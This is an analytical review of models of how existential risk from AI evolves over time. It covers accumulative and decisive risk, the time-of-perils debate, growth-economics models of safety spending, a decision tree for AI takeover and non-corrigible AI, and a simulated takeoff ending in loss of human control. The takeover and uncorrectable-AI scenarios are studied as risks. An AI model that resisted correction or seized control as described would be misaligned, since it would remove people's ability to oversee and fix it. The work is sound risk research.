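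Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread fast, but most of the disrupted economies recovered, so it does little to show that societies would fail to recover from such shocks.

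### What anyone has measured

The most serious weakness of both arguments is that nobody has measured most of the links they depend on. Kasirzadeh does not try to estimate the threshold in her paper, and she calls for simulations to test the feedbacks. Kulveit and colleagues list where the tipping points lie as an open research question. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which argues that small harms could build up through daily use of chatbots, presents its account as an illustration, not as evidence.

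The loss of human skill is the link with the most data. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, cite a study in which students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than a control group in exams taken without it. In another, doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to find growths in the bowel found 21 percent fewer once they lost the AI. In the paper's model, learning needs both practice and some existing skill, so damage can weaken repair: as skill approaches zero, so does the ability to relearn it.

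In their simulations, people keep most of their skill while AI is less than 80 percent as capable as a human expert. Long-run skill then falls steeply, to 16 percent of its full level when AI reaches 90 percent of expert level. But their table, which averages four benchmarks, puts GPT-4 past the threshold of about 85 percent in March 2023. This raises doubts about whether exam-style benchmarks are the right measure, though it doesn't refute the model, since skills could take years to decline to their long-run level.

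The data don't test the collapse. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues fit the rate of forgetting to a single observed decline, which leaves no other data to check the fit. They also fit the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for reliance on technology. The fit is close, but the scores show only gradual change, and the threshold comes from the model's equations.

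One of their results counts against the accumulative hypothesis. In their simulations, periodic AI failures leave people 2.7 times as capable, because the failures force them to practise. Small disruptions could therefore help a society cope with large ones.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar threat to the supply of people who can check AI's work. Firms that automate junior tasks remove the experience that people need to become senior experts, so fewer people can verify what AI does as more work depends on AI. The paper concludes that these forces make human oversight less dependable but don't necessarily lead to collapse.

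People may also recognise the threshold only after crossing it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control might go unnoticed until people have ceded authority. Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring how disruptions combine across sectors and looking for early warnings. One possible warning, based on the spread-and-repair model, is slower recovery as the tipping point approaches. With weakening repair, the extra damage from a small shock halves in about 5 months when f is 0.30 and in about 14 months when f is 0.35. Analysts would need a series of comparable shocks to see this trend in practice, and large societies experience few of them.

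### The curve before transformative AI

Under the decisive hypothesis, the hazard rate stays near zero until some AI passes a capability threshold, so the years before transformative AI add almost nothing to the cumulative hazard. Under the accumulative hypothesis, the hazard rate starts to rise earlier, as damage builds up and smaller shocks become dangerous. A forecaster who considers only sudden takeovers would miss this earlier rise. Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to make a similar criticism of a philosophical model of how humanity might survive AI.

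A halt to AI progress would also have different effects under the two hypotheses. If the danger comes only from an AI that nobody has yet built, stopping in time prevents it. If damage is already spreading faster than people repair it, the hazard keeps rising even if no new model appears. To stop that rise, people would have to disconnect or replace systems already in use, or get better at repair.

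For an event as extreme as extinction, though, the risk curves for the decisive and accumulative routes could look almost the same early on. As repair weakens, damage can stay near its old level for years before it grows out of control. Kasirzadeh's diagram shows a sudden jump for the decisive route and a jagged climb with partial recoveries for the accumulative one. The diagram has no units of time, so readers can't infer a hazard rate from it.

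Smaller harms are a better test. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, failures should spread further between sectors and take longer to repair in the years before transformative AI, whereas the decisive hypothesis doesn't require either trend. A rise in recorded AI incidents would not show which hypothesis is right, because more use of AI brings more incidents even if each stays contained. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as labour's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Tracking these could show that people are losing influence, but not whether the loss has become permanent.

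A gradual catastrophe is also hard to date. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who in 2024 gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to artificial general intelligence and die out as a result. He put most of that probability on losing control between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. A risk curve for loss of control would therefore rise years before one for extinction. Critch also expects the handover to begin only after someone has built such an AI, so a gradual catastrophe doesn't have to raise the hazard before the transition.

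Kulveit accepts that gradual disempowerment matters most if a rapid loss of control doesn't happen first, and adds that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely. If he is right, gradual disempowerment in the years before transformative AI could raise the risk curve early and make the later jump larger.

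## Does the danger fall after the transition? Models from growth economics

Gradual damage and sudden takeovers both explain why the hazard rate might rise, but not whether it falls afterwards. The "time of perils" hypothesis says that it does fall. It is named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that a civilisation able to destroy itself survives if it has the luck or prudence to limit its own powers. The philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord took up the idea. In a version common among people who work on AI risk, AI is both the main danger and the way out of it.

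### How far and how soon the hazard must fall

As noted earlier, a constant hazard makes catastrophe certain in the end, and so does a hazard that falls too slowly. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and after t years has been multiplied by 20/(20 + t). It is then 0.5 percent after 20 years and 0.25 percent after 60. The probability of catastrophe reaches 54 percent after a thousand years and 89 percent after a million, and it keeps rising towards 100 percent. If the multiplier is squared, the hazard is 0.25 percent after 20 years and 0.06 percent after 60, and the probability never passes 18 percent.

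The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, asks what such a fall would have to look like. He starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. (Here v is a value, not the speed of progress.) Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

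V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged, their chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v/r, which counts this century and everything after it, so the benefit is fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half the value of a century whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent. When the risk is higher, halving it adds more to the chance of survival, but the expected future is proportionally shorter. This undercuts the common argument that a high risk of extinction makes reducing it overwhelmingly valuable.

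The argument holds if there is a time of perils, because people who survive it can expect a long future. Thorstad's figures below show the benefit, in multiples of v, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a 20 percent risk per century during the perils.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
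| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

In the bottom row, lengthening the perilous period from 2 centuries to 20 reduces the benefit about fiftyfold, because the chance of getting through it falls from 64 percent to about 1 percent. An AI transition that lasted years or decades would easily be short enough. It would be harder to lower the later risk to the bottom row's level, which would mean a 2,000-fold drop, from 20 percent a century to 0.01 percent.

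Thorstad doubts that anything will cause such a fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would happen or how much it would help. If all nations united, for instance, a government that now represents 5 percent of humanity would have only twenty times as many people to protect. Settling other planets would help mainly against natural disasters, which make up a tiny part of the risk in Ord's estimates.

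In a footnote, he sets aside the argument that AI could end the perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. He thinks this argument raises questions too difficult to settle in one paper. His conclusion that the hypothesis is probably false therefore largely doesn't apply to the AI version.

### A planner who buys safety

Thorstad thinks the best argument for the time of perils is probably an economic one by Leopold Aschenbrenner. It draws on the environmental Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air than extra goods. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, one part of the economy produces consumption goods and another produces safety. The hazard rises with consumption and falls with safety. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption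 and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they move workers and research into safety.

Thorstad objects that most of the feared dangers, including rogue AI, come from technology rather than consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous. For example, someone could use a system for deflecting asteroids to aim one at Earth. The model also assumes that society divides its resources optimally, although each country would prefer to let others pay for everyone's safety.

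Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model so that technology itself raises the hazard. Let A be the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume with it. A planner chooses the fraction x of this potential that people actually use. The rest is the price of safety, which includes bans on risky technologies as well as spending on protection. Consumption, C, and the hazard rate, h, are

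C = Ax

h = cA^α x^β

where c is a constant, α measures how quickly technology adds danger and β how quickly restraint removes it. In their main example α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the hazard if x stays the same, while halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter.

If β is greater than α, people can lower the hazard by keeping their consumption constant and putting all further progress into safety. In the example, each doubling of technology would then halve the hazard. If β is no greater than α, even stopping consumption growth entirely doesn't lower the hazard, and catastrophe is certain unless consumption shrinks towards zero.

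The planner gives up consumption until the last 1 percent costs as much as the safety it buys is worth. In symbols,

C^(1−γ) = βhW

where W is the value of civilisation's whole future, with later years discounted, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With γ at 1.5, an extra dollar does a person an eighth as much good once she consumes four times as much. While people are poor, the left side is larger than the right even when x is 1, so the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard grows along with technology. Later the two sides meet and restraint begins. From then on the hazard is C^(1−γ)/(βW).

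The long-run shape of the hazard curve depends on γ. If γ is above 1, consumption can improve life only up to a limit, so W approaches a ceiling and the hazard falls as consumption grows. For example, with γ at 1.5 and W near its ceiling, a fourfold rise in consumption halves the hazard. If γ is below 1, W grows without limit at the same rate as C^(1−γ), so their ratio and the hazard both settle at constant levels. The table uses the example's other values, including technology growth of 2 percent a year and a discount rate of 2 percent.

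| γ | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4 percent a year, halving every 173 years | 65% |
| 1 | Falls in inverse proportion to time | 0 |
| 0.7 | Settles at 0.3 percent a year | 0 |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the rise and fall in the first row an "existential risk Kuznets curve". They favour a γ above 1 because most economic estimates are in that range, though those estimates are based on people's decisions about their own money and work, not on choices about human extinction.

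Their simulation starts in about 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is now about 0.1 percent a year, an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and it peaks at about 0.18 percent roughly 25 years from now. It rises fast, doubling every 35 years, but falls slowly, so more than nine tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak. By their formulas, the hazard takes about 1,800 years from the peak to reach 0.01 percent a century, the level in the bottom row of Thorstad's table, so this counts as a time of perils only on a very long timescale.

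The hazard falls faster in another version of the model, where safety comes from layers of safeguards. Each unit of production can cause a catastrophe only if every safeguard on it fails, so each added layer multiplies the danger by the same small fraction. The hazard eventually falls by 1 percent a year instead of 0.4 percent, halving every 69 years. As with the chain of barriers discussed earlier, this result depends on the safeguards failing independently.

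Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that Thorstad was criticising an earlier draft and that they believe the new model withstands his criticism. The new model does address his point about what drives the risk, since technology now raises the hazard directly, but not his point about public goods, because a single planner still decides for everyone. It also assumes that people can always eliminate the hazard by using none of a technology's potential. That may be true of a power plant, but giving up the benefits of AI would not restore control of a system that had escaped.

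### Late policy and dangerous progress

In the model, the hazard falls at a rate proportional to the growth rate of technology. If AI raised growth from 2 to 20 percent a year from now on, and the planner kept up, the hazard would eventually halve every 17 years instead of every 173. The total remaining risk would drop from 35 percent to about 4 percent at most, because the world would pass through the same dangerous levels of technology in a tenth of the time.

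In this model, faster growth is safer only if institutions speed up too. If growth jumps to 20 percent at the peak, just when the planner should start to act, and nobody acts for 25 years, the hazard rises about 150-fold and the probability of catastrophe over those years is 73 percent. With the same delay at 2 percent growth, the probability is less than 6 percent.

A policy that improves every year may still be inadequate. In the earlier case where Trammell and Aschenbrenner let policy improve at a fixed pace, protection grows with the square of time. If technology grows in proportion to time to the power 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that catastrophe is eventually certain.

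Some evidence suggests that actual policy is far from optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut that decade's existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 percent. This would remove 5 percent of the risk for about 0.06 percent of world consumption, which implies a β of about 87, compared with 2 in the simulation. With safety that cheap, a planner following the optimal rule would already be buying much more of it. The estimate rests on educated guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if safety were several times more expensive.

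So far the hazard has depended on the level of technology, which makes it a state risk. To add step risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the speed of progress raised to the exponent ζ introduced earlier. With steady percentage growth, the amount of new technology each year is proportional to the amount that already exists, so ζ adds to α. The hump remains if β is greater than α + ζ.

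That condition is easy to break. In the original example, where α is 1 and β is 2, it holds only if ζ is below 1. If ζ is 1, danger grows as the square of technology, which is as fast as restraint can reduce it, so the hazard no longer falls when consumption stays constant. An economy that could manage the danger from existing technology may therefore be unable to manage the added danger from developing more.

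A good policy response makes brief accelerations less dangerous. If the planner is already restraining consumption, a brief acceleration lowers total risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the example, rather than only when ζ is below 1. The threshold is higher because one sacrifice of consumption can protect against many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new pathogens protects in this way, but safety equipment doesn't, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula exaggerates the effect, and they don't offer the model as a thorough study of step risk.

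### What if nobody can correct the AI?

The planner can always change course, which may not be possible after AI takes over the most important decisions. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner describe the possibilities as a tree with four forks. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁. It takes over decision-making with probability p₂. Its goals are incompatible with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they are compatible at first, there is a probability p₄ that the AI is not "corrigible", meaning that its goals can't adapt when circumstances change or someone discovers a mistake. The probability of doom is

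p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the total risk is 19 percent. Counted from the moment of takeover, the risk is much higher. It jumps to 50 percent immediately, then to 75 percent on whatever later date the uncorrected flaw becomes deadly. It stays at 75 percent after that because the AI is both aligned and corrigible in the remaining cases.

The date of the second jump depends on the flaw. An AI with too narrow an idea of human welfare might place no value on something people need, such as breathable air. The flaw would do no harm until the AI discovered a technology that let it economise on air. An AI with too broad an idea might produce something deadly that it counts as good for people. Or the AI might stop working after people had forgotten how to run the economy without it.

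The hazard rises smoothly only if growth has side effects that build up, such as pollution or the spread of dangerous weapons. *The Economics of p(doom)* borrows the formula from Aschenbrenner's earlier model, in which spending on safety offsets the danger from consumption. A corrigible AI would notice the growing danger and spend on safety, so the hazard should rise and then fall. If the AI's values were fixed before anyone knew that consumption was dangerous, it might spend nothing on safety, and the hazard would keep rising with consumption.

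The numerical exercises use two milder formulas. In the one mentioned earlier, the hazard equals ε (epsilon), a constant, times the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at subsistence level and grows at rate g, humanity's expected survival time after the takeover is

√(π/(2εg))

With ε at 0.001, that is 177 years at 5 percent growth and 72 years at 30 percent. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth can move the world past the danger to a safer level of technology, but this model has no safer level, so growth only brings the catastrophe sooner. Under the other formula, in which the hazard levels off at a ceiling, extinction is just as certain but comes later if the ceiling is low.

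*The Economics of p(doom)* therefore traces lasting danger to losing the ability to correct mistakes. But the safe ending is an assumption too, because the paper defines the hazard from an aligned and corrigible AI as zero. The tree also includes existential risk from AI only if AI takes over, so it leaves out catastrophes that people cause using AI. A world that avoided a takeover might still face that danger for as long as the technology existed.

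### How much risk would a planner accept?

The value of γ also determines how much risk the planner would accept. The economist Charles Jones has modelled AI as a source of both growth and extinction risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version of his model, each proportional advance in technology carries the same risk, however quickly it happens. If γ is above 1, the planner stops at some level of technology, because further gains in consumption are no longer worth the risk.

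If γ is 1.5 and every 2.7-fold advance carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, the planner stops when consumption is 36 times the level at which life is barely worth living. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the world is now at about 9 times that level, so the planner would let consumption roughly quadruple and accept a 13 percent risk of extinction along the way. If each advance carries a 1 percent risk instead, the planner stops at 2,600 times that level, after accepting a total risk of 5 to 6 percent.

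*The Economics of p(doom)* arrives at much lower figures, partly because it assumes a better alternative, in which there is no AI takeover and the economy still grows by 1.75 percent a year with no risk from AI. The planner compares this with 30 percent growth and an immediate chance of extinction. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the highest acceptable chance is 45 percent if γ is 1, 0.28 percent if it is 1.5 and about 0.001 percent if it is 2. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on γ, which nobody has measured for choices of this kind.

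If the danger comes later, the planner with γ at 1.5 would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. The planner would accept a hazard that rose toward a permanent ceiling only if that ceiling were below about 0.009 percent a year.

These results weaken the case that the hazard will fall because people will choose safety. The hump appears only if the planner's γ is above 1. At 1.5, the planner would reject any immediate risk above 0.28 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the chance of doom at about 10 to 25 percent and continue to develop AI. They may have very different preferences from the planner's, or may feel that competitors leave them no choice. Either way, they aren't behaving like the planner whose caution is supposed to lower the hazard later. The model could still describe the world after the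 transition if governments took over the decisions, but current behaviour gives little reason to assume it will.

### Reasons to expect a decline

Other arguments for a decline don't need an optimal planner. Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He gives these reasons:

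- Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.
- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation will stop biological attacks.
- Advanced technology will let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter.
- Local production will shorten supply chains, so that industry can regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space will survive disasters on Earth.
- Aligned AI will block misaligned AI and many other threats.
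- Technology will make policies permanent, for example through AI police that enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Most of these remove one danger each. Only the last two could keep every kind of risk low, including dangers nobody has thought of yet, and both depend on AI. But permanence can lower or raise the risk, depending on whether the arrangement is a good one when it becomes permanent. The stable policies that would keep the hazard near zero in Shulman's account resemble the fixed values that make it rise without end in *The Economics of p(doom)*.

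Shulman also argues that a fall in risk can matter a great deal even if it is uncertain. Suppose the later risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent a century. Averaging the two risks gives 0.505 percent, which by Thorstad's formula makes the future worth 197 centuries. Averaging the values of the two futures instead gives about 5,050 centuries, nearly all of it from the safer one. This is a good reason to expect a long future on average, but a weaker reason to expect risk to level off at a low rate, because there is still an even chance of the higher risk, under which the world is likely to end much sooner.

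The research organisation Rethink Priorities is more sceptical of the AI version. In a 2023 report, it lists 18 premises that the case for prioritising existential risk might need, including that aligned AI will be capable enough to deal with the other existential risks. It considers it reasonable to assign a low probability, perhaps below 1 percent, to all 18 being true. If the premises were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be about 2 percent.

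That is too harsh a test of whether the hazard will fall. Rethink Priorities itself calls the premises placeholders and says some may not be necessary. Several concern morality or the value of the future, such as whether future animals will have bad lives, and do not affect the chance of catastrophe. The premises about AI are also related, since an AI able to prevent engineered pandemics could probably help against other threats. The report is more useful for its list of ways the hazard might stay high. For example, AI might make people richer but no safer, or speed up the development of other dangerous technologies.

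Humanity might also survive this period of danger and then face another. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* calls such periods "great filters" and treats the time of perils as the special case with only one. If there were three, each with a 20 percent risk, cumulative risk would rise in three steps to 49 percent, and a calm century after the first would not prove that the danger had passed for good. The report compares 20 combinations of risk and growth in value, and finds that reducing risk has enormous value in only some of them.

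Muñoz Morán's accompanying technical report, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, uses years instead of centuries. One example assumes that the universe ends after 10,000 years and that the risk is 0.22 percent a year for the first century, or one in five in total, and 0.01 percent a year after that. Under the report's formula, humanity's expected survival is about 5,100 years. This falls to about 2,300 if the high-risk period lasts five centuries, and rises to 7,600 if the later risk is a tenth as large. Halving the risk for the first 5 years adds about 29 years to humanity's expected survival, and halving it for the first 50 adds about 290.

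A later risk of 0.01 percent a year comes to 1 percent a century, the worst row in Thorstad's table. In an online discussion, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, Muñoz Morán accepts that a lower figure might be more realistic but says he has no strong intuition about whether risk will fall or rise over the coming centuries. His uncertainty is fair, because the models show what follows from a given later risk but don't measure that risk.

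### Which assumptions give which shape

| Assumptions | Hazard after the transition | Risk curve |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint reduces danger faster than technology adds it, γ is above 1, and policy keeps pace | Hump with a long tail | Levels off below 100% |
| The danger is a single step, and the surviving AI is aligned and corrigible | Zero | One jump, then flat |
| Further dangerous technologies follow | Several humps | A staircase |
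| γ is below 1, or the hazard has a ceiling and nobody can correct the AI | Plateau | Approaches 100% |
| The hazard grows with consumption or technology, and nobody spends on safety | Unending rise | Approaches 100%, sooner if growth is faster |

The case for a hump is stronger if people keep control of AI than if they lose it, because every mechanism that lowers the hazard requires someone, human or machine, to notice danger and respond. The case is weakest if the danger grows faster than institutions can act, as many people expect in an AI transition. A month-by-month simulation can represent this more directly than a model that spans centuries.

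Forecasts for the next few decades can't show whether annual risk will eventually fall or keep rising. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a world with an optimal planner and a world that never spends anything on safety follow the same path for the next 25 years, with the probability of catastrophe reaching about 3 percent. After 75 years, it is about 11 percent with the planner and 17 percent without safety spending.

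## A simulated transition, month by month

A planner who lowers the hazard over decades could do little in a transition that lasts a year or two. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan simulates such a transition month by month. The simulation covers the takeoff period, from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts. The catastrophe it models is an irreversible loss of human control.

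Gan built the model to compare rules for slowing AI down. Its baseline has no such rules, and one developer moves at full speed throughout. The model has few enough parts to remove them one at a time and see how much each one bends the risk curve.

### How the model works

The developer's computing power, or compute, doubles every six months and so grows eightfold over an 18-month takeoff. Half of it goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers.

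Capability, F, is an index that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end of the takeoff. It rises at the speed

speed = φ(F) × √(research compute)

The square root represents diminishing returns, since four times the compute only doubles the speed. The research feedback function, φ (phi), measures how productive research is when an AI of capability F helps. Gan has φ rise tenfold over the takeoff, by the same proportion for each equal step in F, so at F = 0.5 research is 3.2 times as productive as at the start.

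An eightfold increase in compute multiplies the speed of research by 2.8, and feedback multiplies it by another 10, for a 28-fold increase in all. The developer's pace rises from 1.2 percent of the capability range a month at the start to 35 percent by the end.

The hazard rate combines state risk, step risk and protection:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

As before, h is the state hazard per month and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. S is safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) in S halves the hazard at a given capability and speed.

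At the start, the state hazard and the step hazard are each 0.00235 a month and safety knowledge, S, is zero, so the total hazard rate is 0.0047 a month. At the end, the two hazards are each 2.82 a month, or 5.64 together, but the developer has built up 1.55 units of safety knowledge, which divides the total by 4.7 and leaves a hazard rate of 1.20 a month.

### The baseline

The table follows the full-speed path using Gan's formulas. For comparison, the last column shows a constant hazard that reaches the same total.

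| Month | Capability, F | Hazard per month | Probability of catastrophe so far | Same total, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0047 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 4% | 37% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.035 | 15% | 60% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 29% | 69% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 38% | 71% |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 52% | 73% |
| 18 | 1 | 1.20 | 75% | 75% |

The developer is halfway through the capability range at month 15.1 and covers the second half in 2.9 months. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in that period, and nearly half of the total falls in the final month. If the hazard rate stayed at its final level for a whole month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent.

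The hazard grows faster than exponentially. It takes about six months to double at first and about 13 days at the end.

In this simulation, the curve bends sharply more than a year after the Automated Coder arrives. The model starts at that milestone, so it cannot show whether the hazard had already jumped when the Automated Coder appeared. Only 11 percent of the simulated cumulative hazard falls in the first 12 months, so a first year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of safety.

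In the strict sense, the inflection point is the very end of the takeoff. The risk curve steepens until the probability is rising by 30 percentage points a month, then goes flat because Gan assumes the danger is over.

A forecast by calendar date would look much smoother, because nobody knows when month 0 will be. Members of the AI Futures Project give median estimates from 2027 to 2030 for the arrival of the Automated Coder. If the Automated Coder were equally likely to arrive at any time in those four years, and the simulation were right about everything else, the forecast risk would never rise by more than 1.6 percentage points a month.

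### Where the inputs come from

The two most important numbers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. It proposes several ways for the US government to slow development of the most advanced AI, including a legal limit on the existential risk each company may run in a month, as judged by independent assessors.

In a worked example of how such a limit might operate, imagined assessors judge that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The AI Futures Project offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan likewise says his results show what these judgments imply and are not estimates.

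The remaining inputs to the baseline curve are mostly his own assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a full-speed takeoff | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75 percent | AI Futures Project's example |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Past growth of the compute used to train AI |
| Effect of compute on research speed | Square root | Assumed |
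| Research feedback | Tenfold over the takeoff | Assumed |
| Hazard in the upper half of the capability range | 75 percent of the total | Assumed |
| Split between state and step risk | Equal | Assumed |

The assumption about compute has some recent support. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, though he calls this a fast case.

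The 75 percent total is more open to dispute. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan treats it as the top of a range, citing AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. Gan's lower figure is 25 percent, which the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 as the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Gan considers this cautious for a world with a full-speed takeoff, because the forecast also covers worlds without one.

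The total risk affects the height of the hazard curve but not its shape. If the total were 25 percent, the hazard would still rise 255-fold, from 0.001 to 0.25 a month, and three quarters of the risk would still fall in the last 3 months.

Safety knowledge has no effect on the baseline curve either, because of how Gan constructs h and k. He first sets the hazard per unit of capability at full speed, after protection, then raises h and k by exactly enough to cancel the knowledge that the full-speed developer has built up. Safety research matters in the model only when a developer departs from the full-speed path.

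### What makes the curve bend

Three things could make the late months so dangerous: AI speeds up research, compute keeps growing, and each step in capability is more dangerous than the last. Gan gives a formula for the full-speed path that makes it possible to separate them. With t in months, it is

F(t) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.9 × (2^(t/12) − 1)/1.83]

The term 2^(t/12) appears because research capacity, the square root of research compute, doubles every 12 months. The number 1.83 is the value of 2^(t/12) − 1 at month 18, so that F reaches 1 on time. The logarithm and the 0.9 come from research feedback. Without feedback, the path is simply

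F(t) = (2^(t/12) − 1)/1.83

and if compute does not grow either, it is t/18. After a year, the developer has covered 29 percent of the capability range in the baseline, 55 percent without feedback and 67 percent with neither.

The next table compares the average monthly hazard in the upper half of the capability range with the average in the lower half, again for an 18-month takeoff and a total probability of 75 percent. The third column keeps Gan's assumption that the upper half accounts for three quarters of the danger. The last column spreads the danger evenly across the range.

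| What speeds up progress | Months for the upper half | Late hazard as a multiple of early, Gan's assumption | Late hazard as a multiple of early, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and compute growth | 2.9 | 15 | 5.2 |
| Feedback only | 4.3 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Compute growth only | 6.8 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Neither | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The hazard is constant if there is no research feedback or compute growth and danger is spread evenly across capability levels. Concentrating the danger at high capability makes the late hazard 3 times the early one. Research feedback multiplies that ratio by about 3 again, and compute growth multiplies it by about 1.7.

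The same split explains why the hazard rises 255-fold over the takeoff, from 0.0047 a month on the first day to 1.20 a month on the last. The hazard per unit of capability grows 9-fold, feedback makes research 10 times as productive, and compute growth makes it 2.8 times as fast. Multiplying these three factors gives the total rise.

These comparisons hold the length of the path at 18 months and change only its shape. Under Gan's equations, losing a source of acceleration would also lengthen the takeoff. A developer that started at the same speed would take 30 months without feedback, 32 without compute growth and 81 without either.

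The results depend a good deal on the strength of the feedback. In his paper on the allocation of compute, Gan tests cases in which research becomes 3 or 30 times as productive by the end, instead of 10. With a threefold rise, the upper half of the range takes 4.7 months and the late hazard is about 9 times the early one. With a thirtyfold rise, the figures are 1.8 months and 27 times. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research are therefore among the most useful evidence about the shape of the curve.

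A longer takeoff does not smooth the curve in this model. Gan also runs a 36-month version, in which compute grows 64-fold. By his formula, the upper half of the capability range then takes 4.1 of the 36 months, and the late hazard is 23 times the early one, compared with 15 times in the baseline. Nearly all the extra time goes to the early stages, when progress is slow.

That result depends on compute doubling every six months for three years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker write in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) that it is unclear whether compute can keep growing at recent rates through 2030. If compute stopped growing at the start of the takeoff, the multiple would be 9.5 however long the takeoff lasted.

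Whitfill and colleagues also disagree with Gan about feedback. In their model, better algorithms come from investment in compute, so software alone can't drive runaway improvement. In Gan's equations, better AI makes research ten times as productive even if compute never grows. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, a slowdown in compute would weaken both sources of acceleration, and the risk curve would bend much less than in the "feedback only" row.

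### The concentration of danger is an assumption

The simulation's main limit is that Gan decides in advance how much of the danger lies at high capability, so it cannot be used to confirm that the last stretch is the most dangerous.

If q is the share of cumulative hazard in the upper half of the capability range, then

late hazard ÷ early hazard = [q ÷ (1 − q)] × [months in lower half ÷ months in upper half]

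In the baseline, the late hazard is 3 × 5.2, or about 15, times the early one. The 5.2 follows from how fast capability grows, but the 3 is pure judgment, because it depends on q, the share of the danger that lies in the upper half. With q at 90 percent, the late hazard would be 46 times the early one. With q at 25 percent, which would make the early steps the more dangerous ones, it would still be 1.7 times the early one. On Gan's path, the average hazard is higher late than early as long as q is more than about 16 percent. The finding that the hazard rises is therefore fairly robust, but how steeply it rises depends heavily on q.

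The AI Futures Project gives only loose support for the 75 percent share, because it says that the early stages of takeoff might carry less risk than later ones but not how much less. Gan's reason for expecting more of the risk late is that stronger models are more prone to pursue unintended goals and harder to control. The chain of barriers discussed earlier gives another reason, if an AI must overcome several obstacles to seize control.

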